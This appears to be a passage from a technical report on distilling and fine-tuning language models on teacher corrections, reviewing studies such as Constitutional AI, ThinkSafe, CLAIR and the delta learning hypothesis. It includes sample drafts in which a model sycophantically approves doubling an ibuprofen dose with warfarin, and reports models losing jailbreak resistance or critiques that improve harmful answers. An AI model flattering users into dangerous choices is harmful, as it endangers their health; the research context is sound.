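The reverse loss weights each token by the probability the student assigns it, so a fact that the student would almost never write has almost no influence. The forward loss weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes the student for missing a fact the teacher would write. With the forward loss and text written by the teacher, accuracy on the new facts reached 54% in one student and 93% in another. Supervised fine-tuning on corrections is very similar to this, except that the student sees only the token the teacher wrote and not its full set of probabilities. Corrections are therefore well suited to teaching new facts, and a developer should expect the student to learn some.

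The students' mistakes also showed what they lacked. Students that lacked facts followed the right procedure but wrote down wrong values, while those that lacked the skill recalled every value correctly but combined them in the wrong order. A developer can sort the untrained student's mistakes about medicine in much the same way. If the student doesn't know that the two drugs interact, it lacks a fact. If it states the interaction but doesn't apply it to the man's plan, it may lack skill or be too eager to agree.

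### Corrupting the content but keeping the structure

If students mainly learn how to lay out an argument, errors in the teacher's text should do little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on altered versions of 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview. Some alterations changed the content of the steps, and others changed their order or completeness but left the final written solution intact.

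| Training text | Average score on four mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
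| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |

Correct solutions added 9.6 points. Wrong answers reduced that gain by a third, heavy corruption of the digits reduced it by nearly half, and shuffling two-thirds of the steps eliminated almost all of it. Structure clearly mattered more than content, but content had more than the minimal impact the researchers claim. The student model was already good at math and could presumably do basic arithmetic correctly, which would explain why false sums did so little damage. Prior training would not protect a model in this way against a false claim about warfarin if it had learned no pharmacology.

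The last row of the table is the most relevant to corrections, which are usually polished answers without the working that led to them. Students trained on solutions like these did worse than before training.

In the larger and more recent *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Yu, Liang and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They sorted these into 22,222 solutions with correct final answers and 25,778 with wrong ones, and trained separate students on each set. Across four students and two training losses, students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. They also improved on the training problems, although every answer they had seen to those problems was wrong. One student's accuracy on them rose from 13.1% to 34.6%.

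In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues kept only problems that the student had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Training larger students on new solutions to these 444 or 643 problems improved their scores on other tests about as much as training on 3,000 random problems. The students could already solve the training problems, so learning the answers cannot explain the improvement. The most likely explanation is that they made better use of what they already knew. The researchers acknowledge that many of their wrong solutions were nearly right. One used the correct pattern and cancelled terms properly, and was wrong only because it started counting at 2 instead of 1. The results are therefore little evidence about the effect of training on text whose reasoning is wrong throughout.

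Their accuracy and pass@16 figures partly complicate their account. For the 4-billion-parameter student, training on correct solutions raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 19.1% to 42.8%, and pass@16 from 62.8% to 69.6%. Much of the accuracy gain therefore came on problems the student could already solve occasionally. When they trained on the same text with a loss that pushes less hard on tokens to which the student assigns low probability, accuracy rose to 44.1% but pass@16 stayed at 62.5%. The two trained students thus differed by seven points in pass@16 despite having almost equal accuracy. Even the rise to 69.6% need not mean imported capability, because 16 attempts can miss problems the student could already solve. A problem with a 5% success rate has a pass@16 of 56%, and doubling the success rate raises pass@16 to 81%.

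### Losing ability to another model's text

Training can also reduce capability, even when the teacher is stronger than the student. In experiments reported in May 2026, researchers fine-tuned several students on other models' answers to general chat questions. Scores on MMLU and on a test of following formatting instructions mostly held up. Some students did much worse on mathematics that needs long working, and Qwen students got worse even when the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger models. Removing mathematics from the chat data made no difference. A little further training on general chat answers that the student had written before the fine-tuning usually restored its scores.

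Such a quick recovery on text unrelated to the tests means the ability had survived. Most plausibly, the student had adopted the teacher's way of writing and reasoned badly in it. Pass@*k* results give some support, since the gap between one student's scores before and after training narrowed as the number of attempts rose to 64, though it never closed.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to the case of corrections because they varied who did the rewriting. GPT-4.1 wrote a set of answers, and then either a teacher or the student itself, a small Qwen model, rewrote them to make the reasoning more explicit. The untrained student scored about 73% on GPQA, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 it scored between 57% and 60%, and after training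 on its own rewrites 67% to 69%. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as the student's own. Familiarity of the text seems to matter more than the strength of its writer, though the experiment can't fully separate the two. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) likewise found that teachers from distant model families often produced weaker students.

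The loss did not appear on every test. On samples of 400 questions, de la Fuente and Conmy found no clear difference between the two kinds of rewrite on MMLU, and both kinds lowered the student's mathematics score by about the same amount. A developer can't predict from one study which test will show a loss.

They also tested the remedy on a larger student, Qwen3-32B. Training on about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus cut its GPQA score from 70% to 48%. When they mixed in about 3,000 of the student's own answers to unrelated questions from the start, the score was 68.7%. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same unrelated questions did not help, so the benefit came from the student's own writing and not from the extra variety. In a related run, part of the drop came from the student not finishing its answers. It gave a recognisable final answer to about 71% of questions, compared with 98% before training,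 but it also did worse on the questions it finished.

Training a student on its own text does not always prevent capability loss. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that training on correct solutions can still harm reasoning if it suppresses the student's expressions of uncertainty. Corrections that leave out the working may also harm reasoning models. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on final answers alone cut one such model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and sharply shortened its responses.

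### Tests to run before and after training

The baseline must be the student before training, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) also recommends. Comparing two trained students only with each other can hide that both got worse.

The main test is a set of free-response questions in the field the corrections cover, worded neutrally to avoid prompting sycophancy. Half of the questions should ask for facts that appear in the corrections, and half for facts from the same field that do not. Copying facts from the corrections can raise the student's score only on the first half. The student should attempt each question many times, 256 if the budget allows, and the developer should record both accuracy and pass@*k*.

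The developer should retest the untrained student, with help, on questions it never gets right. The help can be a worked example, more room to reason, or the missing fact stated in the prompt. If an example or more room to reason is enough, the student already had the capability. If it succeeds only when given the fact, that fact was all it lacked.

To detect losses, the developer needs both a short-answer exam such as MMLU and problems that require long worked solutions, because a student model's score can drop on one but not the other. The developer should count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

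Two further training runs can help explain a rise. In the first, a fresh copy of the student trains on its own correct answers. If this run reproduces the gain, the gain does not require a teacher. When Kim and colleagues tried this with their small mathematics model, its accuracy on new problems rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 11.6 points when the correct answers came from a better-trained version of the same model. In the second run, the student trains only on corrections in which it could already produce every factual claim in some of its attempts. If the alignment score rises as much as with the full set, imported facts are not needed to explain the rise. The comparison should be an equal number of randomly chosen corrections, since a smaller dataset may have a smaller effect anyway.

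| Result on the neutral exam | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, and pass@*k* was already high before training | Elicited capability |
| Questions never solved before become solvable, but only where the corrections contain the answer | Imported knowledge |
| Questions never solved before, even with help, become solvable where the corrections do not contain the answer | Imported skill |
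| Accuracy and pass@*k* stay the same | Capability in this field probably doesn't explain the alignment score |
| Scores fall, then recover after brief training on the student's own text | Capability suppressed by an unfamiliar way of writing |
| Scores fall and do not recover | Capability probably lost, or harder to restore |

If capability rises, alignment may have improved too, but the alignment score needs adjusting for the capability gain before anyone credits an increase to values. Changes in propensity are best measured on questions that the student could answer reliably before training.

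Gains and losses can cancel out and leave the average unchanged, so the developer should compare results question by question. Kim and colleagues did this and found that the model was losing the ability to solve some hard problems while its average improved. Small exams can also miss real changes. With 200 questions and a score near 70%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a two-point difference between runs is weak evidence of a gain or a loss.

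A fall in measured capability is the easiest result to misread, because it can hide a gain in a particular area. A student can learn facts about warfarin and lose some of its mathematics in the same run, and the new facts may explain its better scores on medical advice. A fall can also raise the alignment score directly. A student that often fails to finish its answers will give harmful help less often, and a test that counts only harmful answers will record this as an improvement.

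## Comparing corrections from weaker, equal and stronger teachers

Capability tests cover only the skills developers thought to test. Comparing teachers avoids this limit because it covers everything the stronger model might have taught. If the student improves as much when trained on corrections from a copy of itself, the gain does not depend on the stronger model's knowledge.

### Changing only the teacher

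The developer collects corrections from the stronger model, from the student as it was before training, and optionally from a smaller model. Each teacher gets the same prompts, drafts and instruction. The developer keeps the same number of corrections from each teacher and trains a fresh copy of the student on each set.

In the warfarin case, suppose the student knows about the interaction but denied it because the man was hoping for a yes. When it checks its own draft for errors, it may well correct the answer. If it never learned about the interaction, it will probably leave the error in place. Training on its own corrections can make the student recall facts more reliably or make it more willing to disappoint people, but it can't teach the student pharmacology it didn't know.

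Suppose the student's alignment score rises by 8 points when it trains on its own corrections and by 12 when it trains on the stronger model's. The student can then gain 8 points without imported capability, although training may have elicited capability it already had instead of improving its alignment. The other 4 points may come from the stronger model's knowledge, but that model may also write more clearly and follow the correction instruction more closely. If the student's own corrections produce no gain, that doesn't prove the gain from the stronger model's corrections was imported, because the student may be bad at writing corrections.

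The argument holds only if the teacher is no better than the student at whatever raises the test score. A model that is weaker on average can still answer questions about drug interactions more accurately, for example. Outside knowledge also shouldn't enter the process in other ways, such as through a reference answer given to the teacher or a strong judge that selects the best corrections.

### Feedback from a stronger model

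By 2023 many developers of open models trained them in two steps. They fine-tuned the student on one model's answers, then had a second model, the critic, choose between pairs of answers and trained the student on those choices. The second step seemed to help a great deal, but it often used a stronger model as well as a different method, since the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the choices from GPT-4.

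Sharma, Keh and colleagues separated the two in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had posted online, and collected answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. Some students trained on one teacher's answers to all of the prompts. Others trained on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts and then trained with DPO on the remaining 90%. For each of those remaining prompts, a critic chose between an answer by the teacher and one by the fine-tuned student. The critic also judged the final test, AlpacaEval, by comparing the students' answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

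When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise a student's win rate by more than 10 percentage points. The one clear exception was Llama 7B, which improved much less with feedback from GPT-4. But for every student model, fine-tuning on the critic's own answers matched or beat fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and then training on the critic's feedback. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, feedback added little or nothing. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer who tries a new correction method and a stronger teacher at the same time can easily credit the method with gains that came from the teacher.

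The student model also made a large difference. After feedback from GPT-4, Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its comparisons and Llama 7B won 45.0%. When the researchers trained each model on preference pairs containing the other's answers, the win rates changed little, to 68.5% and 47.6%. Gains from feedback varied so much between students that a comparison of teachers should not rely on a single student.

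These results concern instruction following, which is all that AlpacaEval measures. Sharma and colleagues note in the published version that alignment can have broader goals. The judging is also a problem, because GPT-4 graded students that had trained on its own prose, and Li and colleagues later found inflated scores in this setup. The win rates are also not adjusted for length. The students of GPT-4 may have gained capability, style or both, but the experiment gives no reason to think that their values changed.

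### Constitutional AI

The best-known case of a model correcting answers without a stronger teacher is Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant they had trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, some written by people and others generated by a model. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant's draft answer recommends an app.

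The researchers then asked the assistant to point out what was harmful in its own answer. It answered that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revision advised against the plan. They repeated both steps until they had four revisions of each answer, each time drawing the instructions at random from 16 written principles. The assistant sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers included worked examples of both in its prompt.

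Finally, they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions from all four rounds, together with the assistant's ordinary answers to harmless requests. The first set covered 182,831 prompts and the second 135,296. (A further stage used reinforcement learning, with a model choosing the less harmful of two answers.)

Crowd workers who compared the models in conversation found the fine-tuned student more helpful and more harmless than the pre-trained model. They found it less helpful but more harmless than the assistant that had written its training text. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm. The comparison with the assistant is the most useful one here, because the student behaved better than its teacher did by default and no stronger model took part. The principles and worked examples had drawn out behaviour that the assistant was capable of but did not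 usually show.

However, the teacher and student were not quite equal, because only the teacher, an assistant model, had learned to follow instructions. Much of the student's gain in helpfulness over the pre-trained model probably came from assistant skills it learned from the teacher's text. Fine-tuning the assistant on its own revisions would have been a cleaner test.

The revisions also showed a trade-off before any training took place. When Bai and colleagues scored them with reward models, each round of revision scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness, though the researchers warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end. A student trained on these revisions may learn the same trade-off, so a rise in harmlessness alone doesn't show that its values improved overall.

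They also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models' revisions were more harmless when the models critiqued the draft first, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large models. Many of the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally more harmless than the drafts. Giving every teacher the same instructions can therefore put a weak teacher at a disadvantage, because the instructions may leave out a step that it needs and a strong teacher doesn't. The developer could run the comparison both with and without a critique step.

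### Self-correction in smaller models

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B. The trained model complied with 42% of harmful requests, compared with 71% for the baseline. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn. The model also ended some answers by repeating the same polite closing lines. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the model's own revisions, which it had learned to imitate.

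The student also learned from stronger models. It had first learned to hold a conversation from answers written by GPT-4, and GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in the second stage. The published scores are for the model after both stages, so they don't show the effect of the self-written revisions alone. Zhang suggests having a more advanced model clean up the revisions, which is sensible for building a product, but the teacher would then no longer be the student's equal.

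Some models are poor critics of their own answers. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters after suppressing their tendency to refuse. Each model critiqued and revised its own answers to 90 harmful prompts, without fine-tuning. The two Llama-based models removed much of the harm. Gemma and Qwen often failed to notice it, and some critiques included suggestions for improving the harmful answer.

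All four still scored fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. Qwen could pick out harmful situations from a list of options, even though it nearly always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong. A model can evidently have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when writing a critique. If such a model's corrections produced no gain, a developer might wrongly conclude that the student needed a stronger model's knowledge.

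A more direct instruction can help. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models that often complied with harmful requests. They told each student that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and answer, and discarded any answer that a separate safety classifier judged unsafe. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the student on the remaining answers, along with its ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

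Lee and colleagues' main safety score averages the rate of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of refusals to harmless prompts, so lower is better. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, it fell from 19.6% to 4.5%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. A student trained on answers to the same prompts by DeepSeek-R1, a 685-billion-parameter model, scored 29.4% on safety, worse than before training. The two training runs differed in the instruction as well as the teacher. When larger teachers from the student's own family were also given the refusal instruction, they did not consistently offer a better balance of safety and reasoning.

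In one case, data from an external teacher improved safety more than the student's own text did. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a safety score of 13.6% (lower is safer) after training on a dataset written by a larger teacher, compared with 19.1% after training on its own text. However, the model trained on the larger teacher's data also refused 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on its own text, and lost about three points of reasoning accuracy.

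None of these students learned safe answers from a stronger teacher, but they did receive outside help. The dataset labelled which prompts were harmful, and a student could have learned to recognise harm from those labels. The classifier that filtered the training text also graded most of the tests, which may have made the results look better than they were. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, offer better evidence that the ability to recognise harm was already there. They found that effective refusals could be activated with only ten examples, which are hardly enough to teach a model what harm is.

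### Labels from a weak model

A teacher can also be weaker than the student. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on human choices between pairs of answers in a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model then labeled the better answer in further pairs from that dataset, and students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters were trained on those labels.

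A reward model scored these students as high as students trained on human labels, or higher. GPT-4, as judge, preferred each group about half the time. Using a stronger labeller hardly helped, since labels from OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B gave similar results and GPT-4's labels gave worse ones in some cases. However, GPT-4 was only prompted to label, while the other two were trained on human choices.

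The weak model wrote none of the training text, which limits what the result can show about imported capability. Students were first fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred answers, which all came from other sources, and then trained on the pairs with DPO. They could have learned facts or skills from those answers regardless of who did the labelling.

Much of the gain did not depend on the weak model agreeing with people. The weak model agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of pairs. Training on all of its labels raised a 1.3-billion-parameter student's reward by 2.61 points over the untuned model, and training only on the pairs where the weak model contradicted the human label still raised it by 1.79. The reward model agreed with the weak model on 44% of those pairs, so its labels there were not simply wrong. Still, because two-thirds of the gain remained when the labels were the reverse of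 the human ones, this setup is not a sensitive test of how much the choice of labeller matters.

### Preferred answers no better than the student's own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had weak models write the text as well. They hypothesize that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what it would write. In a first trial, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers by weaker, older models. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

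The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and about 265,000 prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred answer to each prompt and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better and did not use a judge to compare the two. After DPO, the student's average score on 11 capability tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The official version of the same student, trained on answers that GPT-4o had selected from stronger models, averaged 63.0.

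At first sight this shows that the student improved without importing anything. The scores on individual tests are less tidy.

| Test | Student before | Writer of the preferred answers | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 capability tests | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
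| PopQA (facts about named things) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| Average of six safety tests | 93.2 | 72.5 | 85.5 |

The supposedly weak writer scored twice as high as the student on MATH, so the student may well have learned some mathematics from it. The gain on IFEval is better evidence against the student having acquired the writer's abilities, because the student already scored higher than the writer and improved further. Another run gave a similar result on grade-school mathematics. The student improved from 76.0 to 81.5 using corrections from Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 75.7. Even so, two models with similar averages may solve different problems, so the student could still have learned from the writer.

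Geng and colleagues avoid this difficulty in a smaller experiment. On 50,000 prompts, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Because the preferred answers were its own, they contained nothing new to it. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2 and supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. This rules out capability acquired from a stronger model more convincingly than the main result does, but a gain of 0.4 points is small.

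These results don't show better values, because the capability tests measure knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. The main student got worse on safety. It refused openly harmful requests about as often as before, but its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. The researchers suspect that the pairs trained the student toward weaker resistance, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen was itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the student trained on the Llama pair also fell, to 82.0%, even though the larger Llama model was more resistant than the smaller one. They also suspect that the shared prompts contributed, which is plausible because the official version lost resistance too.

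DPO can also magnify a difference in style. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a student to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two, which raised its average number of headings from 5.9 to 81.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4. If a teacher's corrections contain slightly more warnings than the drafts, DPO on those pairs could produce a student that gives far more warnings than the teacher.

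Teacher strength mattered much more with supervised fine-tuning, which most correction training uses. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned the Tülu student on answers by Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The student's average capability score rose only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and it rose further with each stronger teacher. With DPO, the gains soon levelled off once the preferred answers came from a model about as good as the student. A developer can plot an alignment score against teacher strength in the same way. If the alignment score stays flat while capability climbs, it probably does not depend on the stronger teachers' knowledge.

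### Other differences between the teachers' texts

A curve that rises with teacher strength is harder to interpret, because weaker teachers also make more mistakes and leave more faults uncorrected. In safety training on teachers' reasoning, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety did not rise in proportion to the teacher's size or capability, but that students of smaller teachers lost more general ability. If a weak teacher's student does badly on an alignment test, the cause may be lost capability, so every student in the comparison needs the capability tests.

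Discarding bad corrections biases a weak teacher's dataset toward easy prompts, because those are the ones it mostly succeeds on. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem when they had students answer harmful prompts without the refusal instruction and kept only the prompts on which all five attempts were safe. Training barely changed Qwen3-8B's safety score, which went from 19.6% to 21.3%, probably because the model already handled the remaining prompts well. A fairer method is to keep only the prompts on which every teacher produced an acceptable correction, and to report how many prompts that excludes.

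Training sets with the same number of examples can still differ in answer length. The preferred answers written by Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 709 tokens, compared with 444 in the official Tülu data, so the student that learned from Qwen's answers was trained on about 60% more text per preferred answer. Developers can set a target length in the correction instruction and check that every teacher's corrections meet it.

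The most important difference may be how far a teacher's text is from the student's own way of writing, which seemed to lower GPQA scores in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments. A common measure of this distance is *perplexity*, *e* raised to the power of the student's average loss per token on the text before training. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 1.55 on its own safety answers and 7.35 on a dataset written by a larger teacher. This means the student gave a typical token a probability of about 65% in its own answers and 14% in the teacher's. The measure is imperfect because a stock refusal is easy to predict whoever wrote it.

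A student can lose reasoning accuracy even when its teacher is of similar size. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 write safety data for each other, using the same refusal instruction. The distilled model's safety score improved by 14.3 points, but Qwen's reasoning accuracy dropped by 22.6 points. A developer who compared only the student and a much stronger model from another family could easily have attributed such a drop to the teacher's strength.

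The student's own corrections, written once before training, are also an imperfect baseline, because they become less familiar to the student as training changes it. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, avoided this by using on-policy distillation from a frozen copy of the student that was given extra safety context. With matched data, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on a fixed set of self-written answers or on an external teacher's text.

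The best remedy is to add another teacher, from a different model family but about as capable as the student in the field that the corrections cover. Comparing a student trained on this teacher's corrections with one trained on its own corrections estimates the harm from training on unfamiliar text. (Changing the teacher in this way can also help trace unwanted traits to a particular teacher.) The effect of teacher strength is then the difference between the students trained by this teacher and by the stronger one, provided that the two sets of corrections have similar length and perplexity. If they don't, the developer can have the student rewrite both sets in its own words, much as Xie and colleagues adapted external safety data to the model they were training, and repeat the comparison. The claims in the rewritten corrections need to be checked, as in restyled drafts, because the student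 may garble facts that it doesn't know.

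## Comparing different kinds of correction from one teacher

A second comparison keeps the teacher the same and varies the kind of correction it makes to the draft. Comparing two teachers is less clear because they rarely differ only in strength, and differences in style, errors or familiarity could also affect the result. If training on edits to the values in an answer raises the alignment score and training on edits to its facts does not, knowledge imported from the teacher is unlikely to explain the rise.

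### Four texts from one teacher

The comparison needs drafts whose factual errors can be corrected separately from their poor value judgments. The earlier warfarin draft is a bad choice because it denied the interaction outright, and a teacher can hardly object to the doubled dose without also correcting that denial. A better draft would admit the danger, get a detail wrong and approve the plan anyway.

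| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Untouched draft | "Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding, mostly nosebleeds. But you know your body best, so go ahead and double the dose." |
| Facts edit | "Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding, including dangerous bleeding in the stomach. But you know your body best, so go ahead and double the dose." |
| Values edit | "Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding, mostly nosebleeds. I know you hoped for a yes, but please don't double the dose." |
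| Minimal edit | "Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding, including dangerous bleeding in the stomach. I know you hoped for a yes, but please don't double the dose." |
| Fresh answer | "Please avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin, because the combination can cause serious stomach bleeding. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for knee pain." |

The facts edit may also improve clarity. The minimal edit fixes everything that is wrong and changes nothing else, and the teacher writes the fresh answer without seeing the draft. A separate copy of the student trains on each version, with the same prompts.

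| Comparison | What differs between the training texts |
|---|---|
| Values edit and untouched draft | The decision about the user's plan, with the facts as the student had them |
| Facts edit and untouched draft | Facts and clarity, with the decision unchanged |
| Minimal edit and facts edit | The decision, once the facts are right |
| Minimal edit and fresh answer | Whatever else the teacher would have written, such as new wording, a new structure and extra facts |

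Together, the first three comparisons show whether the effect of the values edit depends on the facts. If *S* is the alignment score after training, the values edit changes *S* by *S*(values) − *S*(draft) when the facts are wrong and by *S*(minimal) − *S*(facts) when they are right. A large gap between the two figures means that facts and values interact. For example, a student might learn to oppose a plan only when the text also explains how dangerous it is.

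The facts edit makes the answer better informed but leaves in the approval of the doubled dose. Training on it could make the student worse than it was before training, so the baseline is again a student trained on untouched drafts. The edits should also be similar in size, because a values edit that changes six words may have less effect than a facts edit that changes thirty, regardless of content.

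### Revised drafts and fresh answers

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared edits with fresh answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote drafts for 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection covering many subjects, and GPT-4-turbo revised them. The researchers told GPT-4-turbo to make each draft clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needed no correction. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much or ignored the required format, leaving about 29,000 pairs of draft and revision. They call this method CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions).

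In a control dataset, Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo answered the same prompts without seeing the drafts. Both datasets pair the student's draft with a better-rated text by GPT-4-turbo, so the teacher's strength cannot explain a difference between them. Two further datasets came from choosing the better of two finished answers. In the first, the student wrote both answers and GPT-4-turbo chose between them. In the second, other models wrote both answers, and the researchers used the judgements already in UltraFeedback.

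The researchers measured how similar the two answers in each pair were. Jaccard similarity is the percentage of tokens in either answer that occur in both. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Jaccard similarity (%) | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| Choice between the student's answers | 39.06 | 1,258 |
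| Choice between other models' answers | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24.35 | 1,607 |

CLAIR's pairs are the closest on both measures, but its revisions are far from minimal. They resemble the drafts only slightly more than two of the student's answers resemble each other. In the published example, GPT-4-turbo corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and then adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

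The student trained on each dataset in five ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. The other four, including DPO, contrast the preferred answer *c* with the rejected answer *d*. DPO controls only the gap between them, so it can succeed while making both answers less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore designed two losses that also control the direction. With *r*(*y*) = β log(*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*)/*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)), which measures how much more likely an answer has become during training, they are

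$$\text{APO-zero: }-\sigma(r(c))+\sigma(r(d))\qquad\text{APO-down: }\sigma(r(c))-\sigma(r(c)-r(d))$$

APO-zero makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. APO-down makes both less likely, but lowers the rejected one more. It suits a student whose own answers are already better than the preferred ones. KTO-pair resembles APO-zero but measures each change relative to the model's overall drift from its starting point.

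The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, in versions from June and August 2024. Before training, the student scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version. The table gives the change in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints, with the average over all 18 in brackets.

| Training method and test version | CLAIR | Stronger Preferred | Choice between student's answers | Choice between other models' answers |
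|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, June | 0.65 (−0.91) | 2.45 (0.49) | 0.65 (−0.91) | −1.95 (−1.63) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, August | 2.70 (0.92) | 5.05 (2.73) | 4.20 (2.55) | 2.85 (0.42) |
| DPO, June | 0.55 (−1.68) | −5.00 (−6.94) | 4.00 (0.56) | 1.10 (−0.74) |
| DPO, August | 5.05 (2.77) | −3.10 (−4.40) | 5.20 (2.71) | 4.30 (2.85) |
| KTO-pair, June | 2.15 (0.79) | −1.20 (−5.21) | 2.45 (−0.51) | −1.00 (−2.89) |
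| KTO-pair, August | 4.65 (2.92) | 2.25 (0.50) | 5.05 (1.13) | 4.05 (1.18) |
| APO-zero, June | 7.65 (2.93) | −1.70 (−2.72) | 4.65 (0.02) | 0.80 (−1.99) |
| APO-zero, August | 5.95 (4.39) | −4.85 (−12.02) | 5.35 (2.19) | 4.65 (1.26) |
| APO-down, June | −1.05 (−5.22) | −6.50 (−12.51) | 3.65 (1.60) | 2.70 (0.64) |
| APO-down, August | −1.20 (−3.61) | 1.65 (0.16) | 4.25 (3.06) | 4.80 (3.52) |

CLAIR with APO-zero gave the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The same loss on Stronger Preferred made the student worse. The researchers argue that a contrastive loss trains the student on any difference between the two answers, and that many differences between a draft and a fresh answer have nothing to do with quality. This explanation of the contrastive results is convincing, although only the reviser seems to have been told to be clear, correct and engaging.

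The order reverses under plain supervised fine-tuning. On the August version, fresh answers added 5.05 points at the best checkpoint and revisions added 2.70. The June figures point the same way, but that row seems to contain errors: two of its entries are identical, and in the last entry the best checkpoint is worse than the average. The reversal makes sense because supervised fine-tuning never uses the draft, so irrelevant differences from it cannot mislead the student, and a fresh answer contains more of the teacher's material. It also fits Geng and colleagues' finding that gains from supervised fine-tuning grow with the strength of the teacher. Part of the gap may come from rambling, though. The student fine-tuned on revisions wrote answers 6,108 characters longer than before training, compared with 1,883 for the one fine-tuned on fresh answers.

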